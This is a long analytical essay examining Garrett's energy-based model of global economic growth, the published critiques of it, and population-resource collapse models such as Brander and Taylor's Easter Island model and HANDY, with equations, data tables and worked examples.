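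In Case 2, GDP falls by 2% in the first year and is 42% lower after 50 years. Accumulated wealth is 73% higher by then, because even a shrinking GDP adds to the total. This would look like a severe and lasting decline if judged by yearly income, but Garrett classifies it as only diminishing returns.

In Garrett's model, GDP grows as long as the yearly increase in energy use, measured in watts, keeps getting larger. If $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ is 4% and $\eta$ is 2%, for example, energy use and GDP both grow exponentially at a steady 2%. GDP can also rise while the growth rate of energy use is falling, provided the yearly increase still gets larger. Garrett's summary of the model gives a stricter condition than the model implies, saying that global GDP growth requires energy consumption to grow faster than exponentially.

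When $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ stays constant and positive, GDP growth and wealth growth both converge to $\eta_{\text{tech}}/2$. In the innovation mode, wealth growth rises towards this value while GDP growth falls towards it. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* finds this pattern after the Second World War. Wealth grew by 0.71% in 1950 and by 2.24% in 2008, while GDP growth fell from 4–5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s to about 3% after 1980. In *Will growth transition to collapse?*, Garrett (2018) reports that wealth and energy use have recently grown by up to 2.3% a year and GDP slightly faster, which matches the equation's result for a civilisation near the top of its S-curve.

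The physical data agree less well. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* estimates $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ in two ways. Working backwards from observed growth gives 4.7% a year for 1990–2010. Adding up measured changes in energy reserves, materials and inflation (which stands in for decay) gives only 1.2% to 1.4%. Wealth grew at about 2.1% a year over the same period, so with the measured figures the GDP condition fails. World production should then have shrunk by nearly 1% a year, but it grew by about 2.7%.

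The measured figure for 1950–1970 was much higher, at about 7%. Garrett suggests that such a burst of discovery takes decades to spread through the economy, which would explain why growth continued after it ended. But the equation includes no such delay, and the measured average for the whole period from 1950 to 2010 was still below the inferred one, at 3.5% compared with 5.1%. Garrett leaves open whether the data or the theory is at fault. The answer affects projections of future growth, because an $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ of 4.7% would sustain growth in wealth of about 2.4% a year, whereas 1.3% would let it fall towards 0.65%.

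### Below zero, better technology makes things worse

In case 4, wealth is already shrinking by 0.1% a year, a rate that would hardly show in most statistics. If technology declines by 1% a year, the losses gradually stop after reaching a total of about 11%. If technology improves by 3% a year, wealth halves over 84 years and then falls to nothing in the next nine.

The mathematical reason is that $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ multiplies $\eta$, so better technology speeds up growth when $\eta$ is positive and decline when $\eta$ is negative. The growth rate has one equilibrium at zero and another at $\eta_{\text{tech}}/2$. When $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ is positive, the equilibrium at zero is unstable, and even the smallest decline accelerates. When $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ is −1%, zero is stable and the unstable equilibrium is at −0.5%. If the decline is slower than 0.5%, the growth rate returns to zero.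 If it is faster, the decline accelerates.

The result that finding more oil could destroy a slowly shrinking civilisation is surprising, and it assumes that $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ stays constant during decline, which the derivation does not support. Growth turns negative when losses of material exceed intake ($\delta$ above 1), but the equation comes from differentiating $\ln(1-\delta)$, which is undefined when $\delta$ equals 1. Just below that point, a rise in $\delta$ from 0.98 to 0.99 in one year halves the growth rate, which corresponds to an $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ of −69% for that year. A further rise of only 0.005 halves it again. The growth rate would have to halve infinitely many times to reach zero this way, so no constant value of $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ can describe a civilisation that passes from growth to decline.

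One can restart the equation below zero by using $\ln(\delta-1)$ instead, but then the part of $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ that represents decay changes sign. If buildings begin to last longer and the excess of losses over intake shrinks by 1% a year, that improvement enters the equation as an $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ of −1%. The mild outcome in case 4a may therefore describe a society that is getting better at preserving what it has, in which case the label "technological decline" would be wrong.

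Reserves and materials keep their signs, so the paradox remains for them. It arises because holding $\delta$ fixed ties losses to intake. If $\delta$ stays at 1.1, every extra tonne of steel brought in causes the loss of 1.1 tonnes elsewhere. In reality, losses from rust, storms and death depend mostly on how much there is to lose.

Suppose instead that civilisation loses 3% of its material each year and takes in 2.7%, so that wealth starts out declining at the same 0.1% a year. If the energy needed per unit of material falls by 3% every year, intake overtakes losses in less than four years and growth resumes. With losses tied to intake, the same improvement would have brought wealth to zero in 92 years. The runaway collapse in case 4b therefore results from how the equation handles decay, and is no reason to expect technological progress to destroy a shrinking society.

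### What could start a decline?

Garrett notes in *Long-run evolution of the global economy* that the solutions to his equation do not switch spontaneously between growth and decline. A growth rate that starts positive either settles at a positive value or approaches zero without crossing it. Decline requires an outside shock, such as disasters severe enough to raise $\delta$ above 1. Garrett adds such shocks as random noise in separate simulations. However, the equation omits the direct effect of shrinking reserves on energy use, which can end growth without any disaster, as in the variant of case 3.

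Garrett's other expression for the growth rate, nominal production minus decay ($\eta = \beta - \gamma$), can cross zero without an undefined logarithm. If $\beta$ is 2% and $\gamma$ rises from 1.9% to 2.1%, growth falls from 0.1% to −0.1%. If both rates then stayed constant, wealth would be only about 9% lower after 92 years. Its actual path depends on how $\beta$ and $\gamma$ change, which a modeller has to specify. Garrett assumes that climate damage will raise $\gamma$, but finds no clear trend in $\gamma$ up to 2008 that could be attributed to climate change.

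Negative growth also raises a measurement problem. Since $C$ is the sum of all past production, it can fall only if real production in some year is below zero. Hanley objects that this cannot happen because people will always produce something as long as they exist. Garrett accepts that negative production sounds impossible in conventional economics, but interprets it as decay that exceeds everything newly made, accompanied by inflation above 100%. He adds that this has been fairly common in particular regions.

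Real gross product could never be negative in standard statistics, because statisticians calculate it by dividing nominal output by a price index. Even if prices rise tenfold, 100 trillion dollars of nominal output becomes 10 trillion in real terms. Garrett defines inflation as the share of nominal output that this adjustment removes, so a tenfold rise counts as 90% and no price rise can reach 100%. Net domestic product, which subtracts the wear on buildings and machines, could in principle fall below zero, but Garrett adds up gross product.

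Hanley also looks at what happened when energy use stopped growing, which in the model means zero real production and extreme inflation. World energy use fell slightly for three consecutive years in the early 1980s, and US consumer price inflation in those years was 6.1%, 3.2% and 4.3%. This compares American prices with world energy use, and Garrett's model is meant for trends over decades, so three years are not a conclusive test. But they do show that energy growth can stop briefly without the collapse in real output that the equation gives when applied year by year.

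## Is world energy use really tied to accumulated wealth?

If the energy-to-wealth ratio λ is constant, dividing the world's power consumption by its accumulated wealth (all past production, adjusted for inflation) should give the same number every year. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* finds that the ratio was nearly constant from 1970 to 2010. It averaged 7.1 ± 0.1 watts per thousand 2005 dollars, and yearly values varied by only about 1%, although world production more than tripled.

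The ± 0.1 is the uncertainty in the average, so it doesn't rule out a slow drift. Garrett's figures for individual years suggest a downward one. In 1980, 9.6 trillion watts supported 1,303 trillion dollars of wealth, or 7.37 watts per thousand dollars. In 2009, 16.1 trillion watts supported 2,290 trillion dollars, or 7.03 watts per thousand dollars, about 5% less. Part of that drop comes from ending in a recession year. With the 2010 figures of 16.9 trillion watts and 2,352 trillion dollars, the ratio is 7.19, only 2.5% below 1980.

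Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020) repeated the measurement for 1980 to 2017 in *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* and found 5.9 ± 0.1 watts per thousand 2010 dollars. The number is lower mainly because it uses a different year's dollars. Here too the ratio drifted down, by about 0.1% a year, from 6.04 in the 1980s to 5.79 after 2010.

The longest series covers 1970 to 2019. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022), in *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, turn the ratio upside down and find 5.50 ± 0.21 trillion 2019 dollars of accumulated wealth for each exajoule of energy used per year. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules.) That equals about 5.8 watts per thousand dollars. They also tried two more familiar economic quantities, and both grew much faster than energy use:

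| Quantity | Growth, 1970–2019 | Yearly trend relative to energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2.8 times | – |
| Accumulated wealth | 2.7 times | −0.02% |
| GDP | 4.5 times | +1.00% |
| Capital stock | 7.9 times | +1.96% |

This comparison is the best evidence for the model. If the annual growth rates of wealth and energy use had differed by only half a percentage point, their ratio would have changed by 28% in 50 years. Garrett uses the same point to answer critics who said in 2011 that λ came from a mere correlation. Many unrelated things rise together, but their ratio usually changes.

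However, the 50 yearly ratios are not independent tests, because about 98% of each year's accumulated wealth was already in the previous year's total. The ratio also fell and then rose, even though its overall trend is flat. The growth factors in the table imply a ratio of about 6.0 trillion dollars per exajoule in 1970. In 2019, accumulated wealth was 3,547 trillion dollars and energy use was 609 exajoules, a ratio of 5.82, which is 6% above the 50-year average. Since the ratio was above average in both years, it must have been lower at some point in between and risen since.

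### A forecast of the 2000s from 1950s data

*Long-run evolution of the global economy* also tests Garrett's growth equation with a hindcast, a forecast of a past period that uses only earlier data. During the 1950s, wealth grew by an average of 0.9% a year, and that growth rate was itself rising by 3.3% a year. These figures give a value for technological change, $\eta_{\text{tech}}$, of $3.3 + 2 \times 0.9 = 5.1\%$. The hindcast holds this value constant, starts with wealth growing at 1.0% a year in 1960, and runs the equation for 50 years.

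Garrett scores the result against persistence, the assumption that the rates of the 1950s simply continue:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{|\text{error of hindcast}|}{|\text{error of persistence}|}.$$

A perfect hindcast scores 100%, and one no better than persistence scores zero.

| Yearly rate | Persistence | Hindcast | Observed, 2000–2010 | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of wealth | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 88% |
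| Growth of energy use | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Rise in the growth rate of wealth | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Growth of GDP | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 91% |

These are good results for an equation with one fitted number, but the benchmark is easy to beat. It is also inconsistent, because wealth growth cannot stay at 1.0% for 50 years while GDP grows at 4.0%. Each year's production adds to wealth, so wealth growth must climb towards 4%. Starting from 1.0% in 1960, it would have reached 2.8% by 2010. The hindcast is still more accurate than a benchmark using that figure, but persistence's error for the growth of energy use falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.4.

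The forecast also uses no energy data. Garrett brings in energy only at the end, when he compares its observed growth with the predicted growth of wealth. Most of the score is therefore evidence that economic growth slows in a particular way, but little evidence about whether energy causes it.

A second test measures the slowdown directly. The equation implies that each extra percentage point of wealth growth lowers the yearly rise in the growth rate by two points. The figure fitted to data since 1950 is 2.54 ± 0.54, which puts the predicted value at the edge of the 95% range. Steady GDP growth alone would produce a figure of one because of how the two rates are defined, and the data show a stronger slowdown than that.

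Garrett expects the coming century to be harder to forecast. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* attributes part of the hindcast's success to a mid-twentieth-century burst of fossil fuel discoveries, whose effect has nearly ended.

### Did the ratio hold before 1970?

Garrett and his co-authors answer doubts about the short record by noting that the half-century after 1970 covers two-thirds of all growth in human energy use. But a sum over all of history also has implications for earlier centuries, which Hanley (2025) checked in *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'*.

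The data published with the 2022 paper put world energy use in AD 1 at 46 exajoules. Hanley points out that the world did not reach that level until 1902. Using the historian Ian Morris's estimates of energy use per person, he gets about 5.5 exajoules for AD 1. With 226 million people then alive, 46 exajoules would mean that each used about two and a half times as much energy as the average person in 2019. Dividing the team's estimate of wealth in AD 1, 250 trillion dollars, by the constant ratio of 5.50 gives a figure close to 46. The energy figure was therefore probably calculated from the ratio, in which case it is not evidence for it.

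One can test the earlier period without knowing how much wealth existed in AD 1, because a constant λ also fixes how much each new dollar of production adds to yearly energy use. Garrett and colleagues estimate production in AD 1 at 0.147 trillion 2010 dollars a year. Even if output had never grown, 1,800 years of it should have raised yearly energy use by about 49 exajoules. By Hanley's figures, it rose by about 15 exajoules, to roughly 20 in 1800. Ancient statistics are poor, but to close that gap, the true increase in energy use would have to be more than three times Hanley's figure, or true production less than a third of the estimate.

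Hanley's second finding is that the ratio of accumulated wealth to energy use rises after 1970 when he recalculates wealth by adding up the production figures in the 2022 dataset. Much of this disagreement with Garrett and colleagues comes from the starting value. Hanley's sum starts at zero in AD 1, whereas theirs starts at 250 trillion dollars, equal to 1,700 years of production at the rate of that time. They got that figure by assuming wealth was then growing as fast as population, at 0.059% a year.

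If the 250 trillion dollars is removed from their totals, the ratio of wealth to energy use rises by about 11% between 1970 and 2019 instead of falling by about 4%. In the 2020 paper, Garrett and colleagues report that doubling the starting value lowers λ from 5.9 to 5.2, while halving it raises λ to 6.2. They consider this sensitivity small, which it is compared with the growth of the economy since 1980, but it is several times larger than the ± 0.1 they attach to λ.

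People had been producing things for thousands of years before AD 1, so starting from zero isn't the right correction either. Hanley therefore built another series that starts in 14,000 BC. In this series the ratio falls from about 1700 to 1970 and then rises, slightly faster than in his first calculation. The flat stretch that Garrett measured therefore looks like the bottom of a long curve.

Hanley still calls the hypothesis probable from 1970 onwards in the abstract of his critique, and he describes the 50-year relation as close but not flat in his later paper. The journal *Earth System Dynamics*, which had published the 2022 paper, rejected the critique, partly because the editors found it unclear, but encouraged him to submit a substantially revised version.

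### Can anyone measure accumulated wealth?

In the journal's open review of Hanley's manuscript, the debate soon moved from old energy data to the meaning of wealth. Andrew Jarvis, who works on similar models, wrote that a sum of all past production "has perfect memory" and leaves out the decay of what people have built. In his view, using inflation to account for that decay contradicts the sum.

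Garrett, who was one of the referees, replied that the sum does not retain everything ever produced, because the adjustment for inflation already removes what has decayed. He added that, averaged over time, the inflation rate is the inverse of the energy return on energy invested, which is the energy people obtain per unit of energy spent obtaining it. Inflation of 4% a year would then mean a return of 25 to one. This second claim has the same fault as equating inflation with the decay parameter, because the result changes if inflation is measured monthly, so it does not answer Jarvis's objection.

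Garrett and colleagues (2022) also defend long memory by calculating that capital in conventional growth models loses 20% of its value each year, and so half in 3.5 years. They call this preposterous. But their 20% includes consumption. In those models, goods that people consume, such as bread, never become capital, so consuming them doesn't make a bridge wear out faster. If the bridge wears out at 5% a year, it takes about 14 years to lose half its value.

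The 2020 paper offers a better defence. If a steady share of production goes into lasting things each year, their total will be proportional to the sum of all production, even though most of what was produced no longer exists. Accumulated wealth would then stand in for a real stock. But the measured capital stock grew 7.9 times from 1970 to 2019, while accumulated wealth grew only 2.7 times. Garrett and colleagues reply, correctly, that official capital leaves out people, knowledge and culture, but nobody has measured a stock that includes them.

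Blair Fix, another referee, doubted the production figures. Economists observe flows of money, and converting them into real output requires many choices about prices, none of which is uniquely correct. He therefore expected the ratio of wealth to energy use to depend heavily on the dataset.

One of those choices is how to add up amounts in different currencies. Garrett uses market exchange rates. The alternative, purchasing power parity, adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. Garrett and colleagues argue that this adjustment is unnecessary for humanity as a whole, which has only one basket of goods. Fix replied that the historical estimates they rely on already use purchasing power parity, so Garrett's method changes partway through the series. Hanley questioned whether anyone could find a market exchange rate between the dollar and the Roman denarius.

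Garrett and colleagues convert the older figures by dividing them by 1.205, the average factor by which the two methods differed from 1970 to 1992, when it showed no clear trend. A constant factor would change the value of λ but not how steady it is. The factor has probably changed since then, because poorer countries such as China and India have grown faster than rich ones, and measuring by purchasing power gives their output more weight. World production has therefore grown faster when measured by purchasing power, which would make the ratio of wealth to energy use rise more steeply.

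### What happens when energy use stops growing?

A constant λ of 5.50 trillion dollars per exajoule ties real production to the yearly increase in energy use. World production of about 85 trillion dollars in 2019 therefore corresponds to an increase of roughly 15 exajoules a year. Energy use would have to keep rising by that amount every year to hold GDP steady, and if it stayed flat, real production would be zero.

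The 2022 paper accepts this conclusion and suggests that it would appear as hyperinflation, perhaps as a stage on the way to complete collapse. Two years earlier, the same three authors had described a milder outcome in which energy use stays constant and inflation-adjusted production could remain positive, with all of it going to consumption and upkeep. Only the harsher outcome is compatible with a constant λ, because accumulated wealth includes all production. If production continues while energy use is flat, the ratio of energy use to wealth has to fall.

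Energy use has fallen in two recent recessions. The largest drop in Hanley's series was 8.1 exajoules, in the 2009 recession. For that year alone, the equation gives real production of minus 45 trillion dollars, but the world actually produced more than 60 trillion. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, energy use fell by about 4%, or some 24 exajoules, for which the equation gives about minus 130 trillion dollars. GDP actually fell by about 3%, to a little over 80 trillion, and there was no worldwide hyperinflation in either year.

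Garrett and colleagues say the relation does not apply to single years, and they specifically exclude recessions and pandemics. Averaged over ten years at a time, production per added exajoule is 5.9 ± 2.2 trillion dollars, close to the expected 5.50 but with a wide spread. Hanley objects that they derived the relation from yearly data and so should accept yearly tests. This seems too strict, because a sudden recession idles factories without demolishing them, and energy use can recover when they restart.

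By Garrett's figures, energy use rose by 5% in 2010 while wealth rose by less than 3%, which brought the ratio of energy use to wealth back to its usual level. The recovery from 2020 was weaker. The world produced about 170 trillion dollars in 2020 and 2021 together, which should have raised yearly energy use by 5%, but energy use in 2021 was only about 1% above its 2019 level.

If the equation applies only over ten-year periods, the 2009 data don't refute it, but its claim about zero production becomes hard to test. A test would need about a decade of flat world energy use, and there has been none since 1970.

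### GDP has grown faster than energy use

Both sides agree that the world produces more per unit of energy than it used to. The increase was about 1% a year from 1970 to 2019. Hanley regards this as good news and attributes it to more efficient engines, motors and factories. He expects that GDP would keep rising if energy use levelled off, until efficiency reached its physical limits. His argument that an average over millions of changing firms cannot stay constant fits this ratio, which has changed.

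Garrett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same trend. If energy use $E$ equals $\lambda W$, where $W$ is accumulated wealth, then

$$\frac{Y}{E} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{Y}{W}.$$

With λ constant, production per unit of energy can rise only if $Y/W$, the growth rate of wealth, also rises. Greater efficiency would therefore make energy use grow faster. This claim applies only to the world as a whole, unlike Jevons' paradox, in which a more efficient technology ends up using more fuel.

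This prediction fit the data well until about 2010. From 1980 to 2010, wealth grew by 2.06% a year and energy use by 1.98%. From 2010 to 2017, wealth growth rose to 2.33%, as expected, but growth in energy use fell to 1.60%. The 2020 paper says the cause is unknown and suggests that the period was short or that statisticians had underestimated inflation. Correcting for inflation would bring wealth growth down to 1.60% only if real production in those years was nearly a third smaller than reported.

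The gap has since widened. By 2024, world energy use was roughly 7% above its 2019 level, while GDP at market exchange rates was about 13% higher. Energy use grew by about 1.3% a year. The world produced some 450 trillion dollars over those five years, which increased accumulated wealth by about 2.4% a year. At 5.50 trillion dollars per exajoule, this production should have added about 80 exajoules to yearly energy use, but the actual increase was a little over 40. The world therefore produced 10 to 12 trillion dollars for each exajoule added, above the range of 5.9 ± 2.2 that Garrett and colleagues found for earlier decades.

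The pandemic accounts for part of the shortfall. In 2023 and 2024 energy use grew by about 2% a year, much closer to the growth of wealth. But growth in energy use had already slowed in the 2010s, and the recovery has not made up the difference. By 2024 the ratio of wealth to energy use had reached about 6.1 trillion dollars per exajoule, 11% above the 50-year average.

According to the 2020 paper, a sustained downward trend in λ would count against the paper's thesis, because it could show that production is separating from energy use. Energy use would now have to grow by about 2.4% a year to keep λ at its new, lower level. If it keeps growing at the 2019–2024 rate, λ will fall by about 1% a year and be another 10% lower by the mid-2030s.

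## What happens when a population lives on a limited natural resource?

Unlike Garrett's model, population-and-resource models have separate equations for people and for the land that feeds them, and they model the collapse of the population. They derive from the predator-prey equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote in the 1920s, with people as the predators and forests, soil and game as the prey.

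### An island and its forest

Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, use only two equations. An island has $L$ people and a resource stock $S$, which stands for its forest and soil together:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right) - \alpha\beta LS, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = L\,(b-d+\phi\alpha\beta S).$$

In the first equation, the resource regrows logistically towards a maximum $K$. People spend a fraction $\beta$ of their labour harvesting it, and $\alpha$ measures how productive that labour is. The harvest per person is proportional to the stock, so it shrinks as the forest thins. In the second equation, $b-d$ is the negative growth rate of a population with nothing to harvest. The constant $\phi$ sets how much the harvest per person raises births and lowers deaths.

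Brander and Taylor measure time in decades. They set $K$ at 12,000 units, $r$ at 0.04, $\alpha$ at 0.00001, $\beta$ at 0.4, $b-d$ at −0.1 and $\phi$ at 4. The population holds steady only when the harvest exactly offsets the natural decline of 10% a decade, which fixes the stock. The stock then fixes the number of people:

$$S^* = \frac{0.1}{4\times 0.00001\times 0.4} = 6{,}250, \qquad L^* = \frac{0.04}{0.00001\times 0.4}\left(1-\frac{6{,}250}{12{,}000}\right) \approx 4{,}792.$$

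Neither $r$ nor $K$ appears in the formula for $S^*$. An island with faster-growing trees therefore ends up with more people, but no more forest and no more food per person, much as Malthus argued. Better tools can reduce the population. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the equilibrium stock to 3,125 units, which supports about 3,700 people instead of 4,792.

Starting with 40 settlers around AD 400, the simulated population reaches about 10,000 some 900 years later, more than twice its equilibrium. Growth stops only when the stock has fallen to 6,250 units. By then 10,000 people are harvesting 250 units a decade from a forest that regrows 120, so the stock keeps falling and the population falls with it. The simulation has about 3,800 people left in 1722, when Dutch ships arrived and the actual population was about 3,000. (Recent archaeology and genetics contradict the population crash that the model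 set out to explain.)

Brander and Taylor attribute the overshoot to slow regrowth. Easter Island's palm takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, whereas the common palms elsewhere in Polynesia take seven to ten. When Brander and Taylor raise the regrowth rate $r$ from 0.04 to 0.35 to represent the faster palms, the population peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, an overshoot of less than 1%. Above 0.71, the oscillation disappears. A fast-growing forest thins as soon as harvesting exceeds regrowth and recovers as soon as harvesting eases, so people feel the limit early. They can overharvest a slow-growing forest for centuries before they feel it. With the slow palms, each full swing near the equilibrium takes about 1,500 years and is about a fifth as large as the one before.

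The same equations may explain why twelve "mystery islands" that Polynesians had settled were uninhabited by the time Europeans arrived. With these parameters, an island with a maximum stock below 6,250 units can never support a lasting population, and eleven of the twelve have relatively small resource capacities. On any larger island, the model always ends at an equilibrium with people still living there. Wolcott and Conrad, in *Agroecology of an Island Economy*, consider this the wrong pattern for an island whose population peaks and then declines for good.

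### Stored wealth and famine

HANDY adds stored wealth and social classes to the island model. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, describe commoners $x_C$, elites $x_E$, nature $y$ and wealth $w$ with four equations, whose Greek letters have new meanings:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x_C &= \beta_C x_C - \alpha_C x_C\\
\dot x_E &= \beta_E x_E - \alpha_E x_E\\
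\dot y &= \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta x_C\, y\\
\dot w &= \delta x_C\, y - C_C - C_E
\end{aligned}$$

The first two equations give each class's population change as births minus deaths. Nature regrows logistically towards $\lambda$, and only commoners draw on it, at a depletion rate $\delta$ per worker. Everything they extract becomes wealth, which both classes consume. Nature and wealth share an invented unit, the eco-dollar.

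Famine depends on the store of wealth. In the standard settings, each commoner consumes a full ration $s$ a year as long as the store holds at least ten years' worth of rations. Below that, rations shrink in proportion to what is left:

$$C_C = \min\!\left(1,\frac{w}{w_{th}}\right)s\,x_C, \qquad C_E = \min\!\left(1,\frac{w}{w_{th}}\right)\kappa s\,x_E,$$

where $w_{th}$ is the ten-year store and $\kappa$ is the number of rations an elite receives for each one a commoner gets. The death rate rises from 1% a year on a full ration to 7% on none, while the birth rate stays at 3%. A well-fed population therefore grows by 2% a year and a starving one shrinks by 4%. Births and deaths balance at two-thirds of a ration, so even the "sustainable" population in the standard runs is permanently underfed.

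In a society without elites, nature can support the most people when it is at half its capacity, because it regrows fastest at that level. Motesharrei and colleagues call the depletion rate that leads to this level optimal, and run the model at multiples of that rate. The equilibrium values below follow from their formulas.

| Depletion rate (optimal = 1) | Nature at equilibrium, share of capacity | Population at equilibrium | Result of the run |
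|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75,000 | Settles smoothly |
| 2.5 | 20% | 48,000 | Overshoots, then swings ever less and settles |
| 4 | 12.5% | 32,800 | Repeated cycles of growth and collapse |
| 5.5 | 9% | 24,800 | Population, nature and wealth all fall to zero |

Heavier depletion lowers the equilibrium population, but it also fills the store faster while nature lasts. After nature has declined, people can live off the store, as the villagers lived off their standing trees, so the population keeps growing.

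Motesharrei and colleagues call the collapse in the last run irreversible, and they list HANDY's ability to produce such collapses without a built-in extinction threshold as an advantage over earlier models. But their equations can't produce an irreversible collapse in a society without elites. Both terms in the equation for nature are proportional to $y$, so nature can shrink to a minute remnant but never to zero. Once most of the workers have died, the remnant regrows. When nature is back at full capacity, each survivor gathers about seven rations a year, and the population recovers. The zero must therefore come from computing the run in one-year steps at single precision. Permanent collapse may still be the more realistic outcome, since a real forest wouldn't regrow from a billionth of a tree, but modelling it requires an explicit threshold below which nature cannot recover.

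Another pair of runs shows that depletion per person matters more than depletion per worker. When there is one non-worker for every four workers, everyone consumes equally, and each worker depletes the resource at five times the optimal rate, the society collapses completely. With six non-workers for every worker and the same rate per worker, the society survives because average depletion per person is less than a fifth as high. Motesharrei and colleagues point out that a shorter working week for everyone would have the same effect.

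### Collapse through inequality

When a modelled society without elites collapses, it does so because people exhaust nature. A society with elites can also collapse while nature is abundant, because it runs out of workers. Motesharrei and colleagues show this by taking the run that settled smoothly and adding an elite population of 0.001 people, with each elite person consuming 100 times as much as a commoner.

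For about 500 years the two runs look alike. But when commoners are down to two-thirds of a ration and their population has stopped growing, each elite still receives 67 rations, so the elite population keeps growing by 2% a year. By year 650 there are roughly 400 elites, who consume as much as 40,000 commoners. The store runs down and the commoners starve. The elites then die out because nobody is left to produce anything, and nature returns to full capacity. Motesharrei and colleagues compare this to the Maya collapse, after which nature recovered but the population did not. If depletion is also 15 times the optimum, nature and labour both fail, and society collapses sooner and from a much smaller population.

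In *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, Akhavan and Yorke (2019) prove that this outcome doesn't depend on HANDY's exact formulas. They consider any society in which the elites' growth rate is never below the commoners' and the elite population is still growing when the commoner population has stopped. The number of commoners per elite can then never rise, and it drops by at least a fixed fraction whenever the commoner population levels off. Since neither population can grow without limit, the commoners must eventually die out, and the elites who depend on them follow. Akhavan and Yorke define "collapse" as both populations tending to zero, which they acknowledge is much stricter than archaeologists' definition. The proof still holds if harvests, regrowth and the degree of inequality vary over time.

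It also holds for any $\kappa$ above one. If elites consume only 1% more than commoners, then in HANDY's standard settings their population grows by 0.04% a year whenever the commoner population is constant. Their share would take about 1,700 years to double, but the society would still collapse. The size of the consumption gap therefore mainly affects how long the collapse takes. Collapse occurs because elites' children all remain elites, do no productive work and have the first claim on food.

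Akhavan and Yorke therefore let elites lose their rank by adding a flow $\mu x_E^2$ from elites to commoners, so the share of elites who drop out rises with the size of the class. Inheritance by the eldest son has a similar effect, because younger sons must make a living another way. With this flow, the model can settle at an equilibrium with both classes present for some parameter values but not all.

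Motesharrei and colleagues found a different way to stabilise an unequal society, and they present it as evidence for policies that reduce inequality and limit birth rates. They lower $\kappa$ to 10 and the elites' birth rate to 2%, but they raise the commoners' birth rate from 3% to 6.5%. At the resulting equilibrium, commoners live on a twelfth of a ration and die at 6.5% a year, which implies an average life of about 15 years. The equilibrium also requires the birth rates to match an exact formula. The run shows that an unequal society can avoid collapse in HANDY, but it is poor evidence for the policies.

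They also write that the simulations of unequal societies are the closest to today's world. But the collapse in those simulations requires a hereditary class that grows as fast as well-fed commoners do, and birth rates in rich societies have generally fallen as incomes have risen. The result fits a closed aristocracy in a farming society much better than it fits modern income inequality.

A society's starting point can matter as much as the model's parameters. Tonnelier (2023), in *Sustainability or Societal Collapse*, maps HANDY's long-run outcomes for different rates of depletion and degrees of inequality, and finds ranges in which either a stable equilibrium or cycles of prosperity and collapse are possible. Two societies with the same depletion rate and inequality could then have different fates because one began with more people or less forest. A large enough disturbance could also move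 a society from one outcome to the other. However, Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, find that small random shocks seldom change HANDY's outcomes much.

### Non-renewable resources and lasting damage

HANDY combines forests, minerals and sunlight in a single variable, $y$, which always regrows. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) models non-renewable resources separately. Its model builds on the single-class version of HANDY, which has no elites, in *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model* (Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma, 2019). The four variables are population $x$, renewable nature $y$, a non-renewable stock, and the reserves that people have built up from both.

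They also change how extraction works. In the earlier models a worker's harvest rises in proportion to nature without limit. Here people extract

$$\frac{h\,x\,y}{x+y},$$

which can never exceed $h$ per person, however abundant nature is, or $h$ per unit of nature, however many people there are.

Any population that lasts must eventually live on renewable nature alone, because it will have used up everything else. Let $B$ be the amount each person consumes at equilibrium and $C$ the capacity of nature, which is also its fastest rate of regrowth in the model's units. People must be able to extract what they consume, so $h$ has to exceed $B$. When they extract exactly $B$ each, nature loses a fraction $h-B$ of itself per unit of time. It can replace that only if $h-B$ is less than $C$. Together these conditions give

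$$B < h < B + C, \qquad x = \frac{(B+C-h)(h-B)}{B}, \qquad y = B+C-h.$$

With $C=1$ and $B=0.5$, an extraction rate of $h=1$ gives an equilibrium of 0.5 for both population and nature. This is the largest population that any extraction rate can sustain. At $h=1.4$, population is down to 0.18, a loss of nearly two-thirds, and nature is down to 0.1. Slightly past $h=1.5$, the whole population is lost. At $h=1.6$, for example, the formula gives a negative population, so no lasting level exists.

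A non-renewable stock can delay a population's collapse, but it does not change these limits. When Badoual and colleagues triple the initial stock in a society that consumes more than it can extract from nature, the population reaches a higher peak and lasts longer before it dies out. They warn that a much larger stock can create the illusion of a steady state.

Satisfying the inequality does not guarantee survival either. The equilibrium must also be stable; otherwise the population may cycle indefinitely. Even when a suitable equilibrium exists, the population may not reach it from a given starting point. In one run, people consume about 1.67 units each at equilibrium and extract at $h=2.5$, within the range of 1.67 to 2.67 that the inequality allows. The population overshoots its equilibrium of 0.08 and dies out.

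Badoual and colleagues use that run to test late action. At time 13 (in arbitrary units, not years), they cut $h$ to 1.4. Nature recovers and people survive for longer, but they still die out because 1.4 is less than the 1.67 they consume, which violates the inequality. When consumption also falls to 1 at the same time, the permitted range for $h$ becomes 1 to 2, and the population settles at 0.24. In another run, where consumption was already 1, reducing extraction alone was enough.

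The intervention must also come early enough, because nature and the population are both shrinking. Badoual and colleagues report that a slightly later intervention would have failed. Once the rescued society has stabilised, it can go back to its old habits without collapsing, because its population is much smaller than at the peak and it has no non-renewable stock left to fuel another boom. The cut in consumption would be severe in practice. Badoual and colleagues explain that $B$ represents what a society needs to function, so lowering it means spending less on things like health, education and security.

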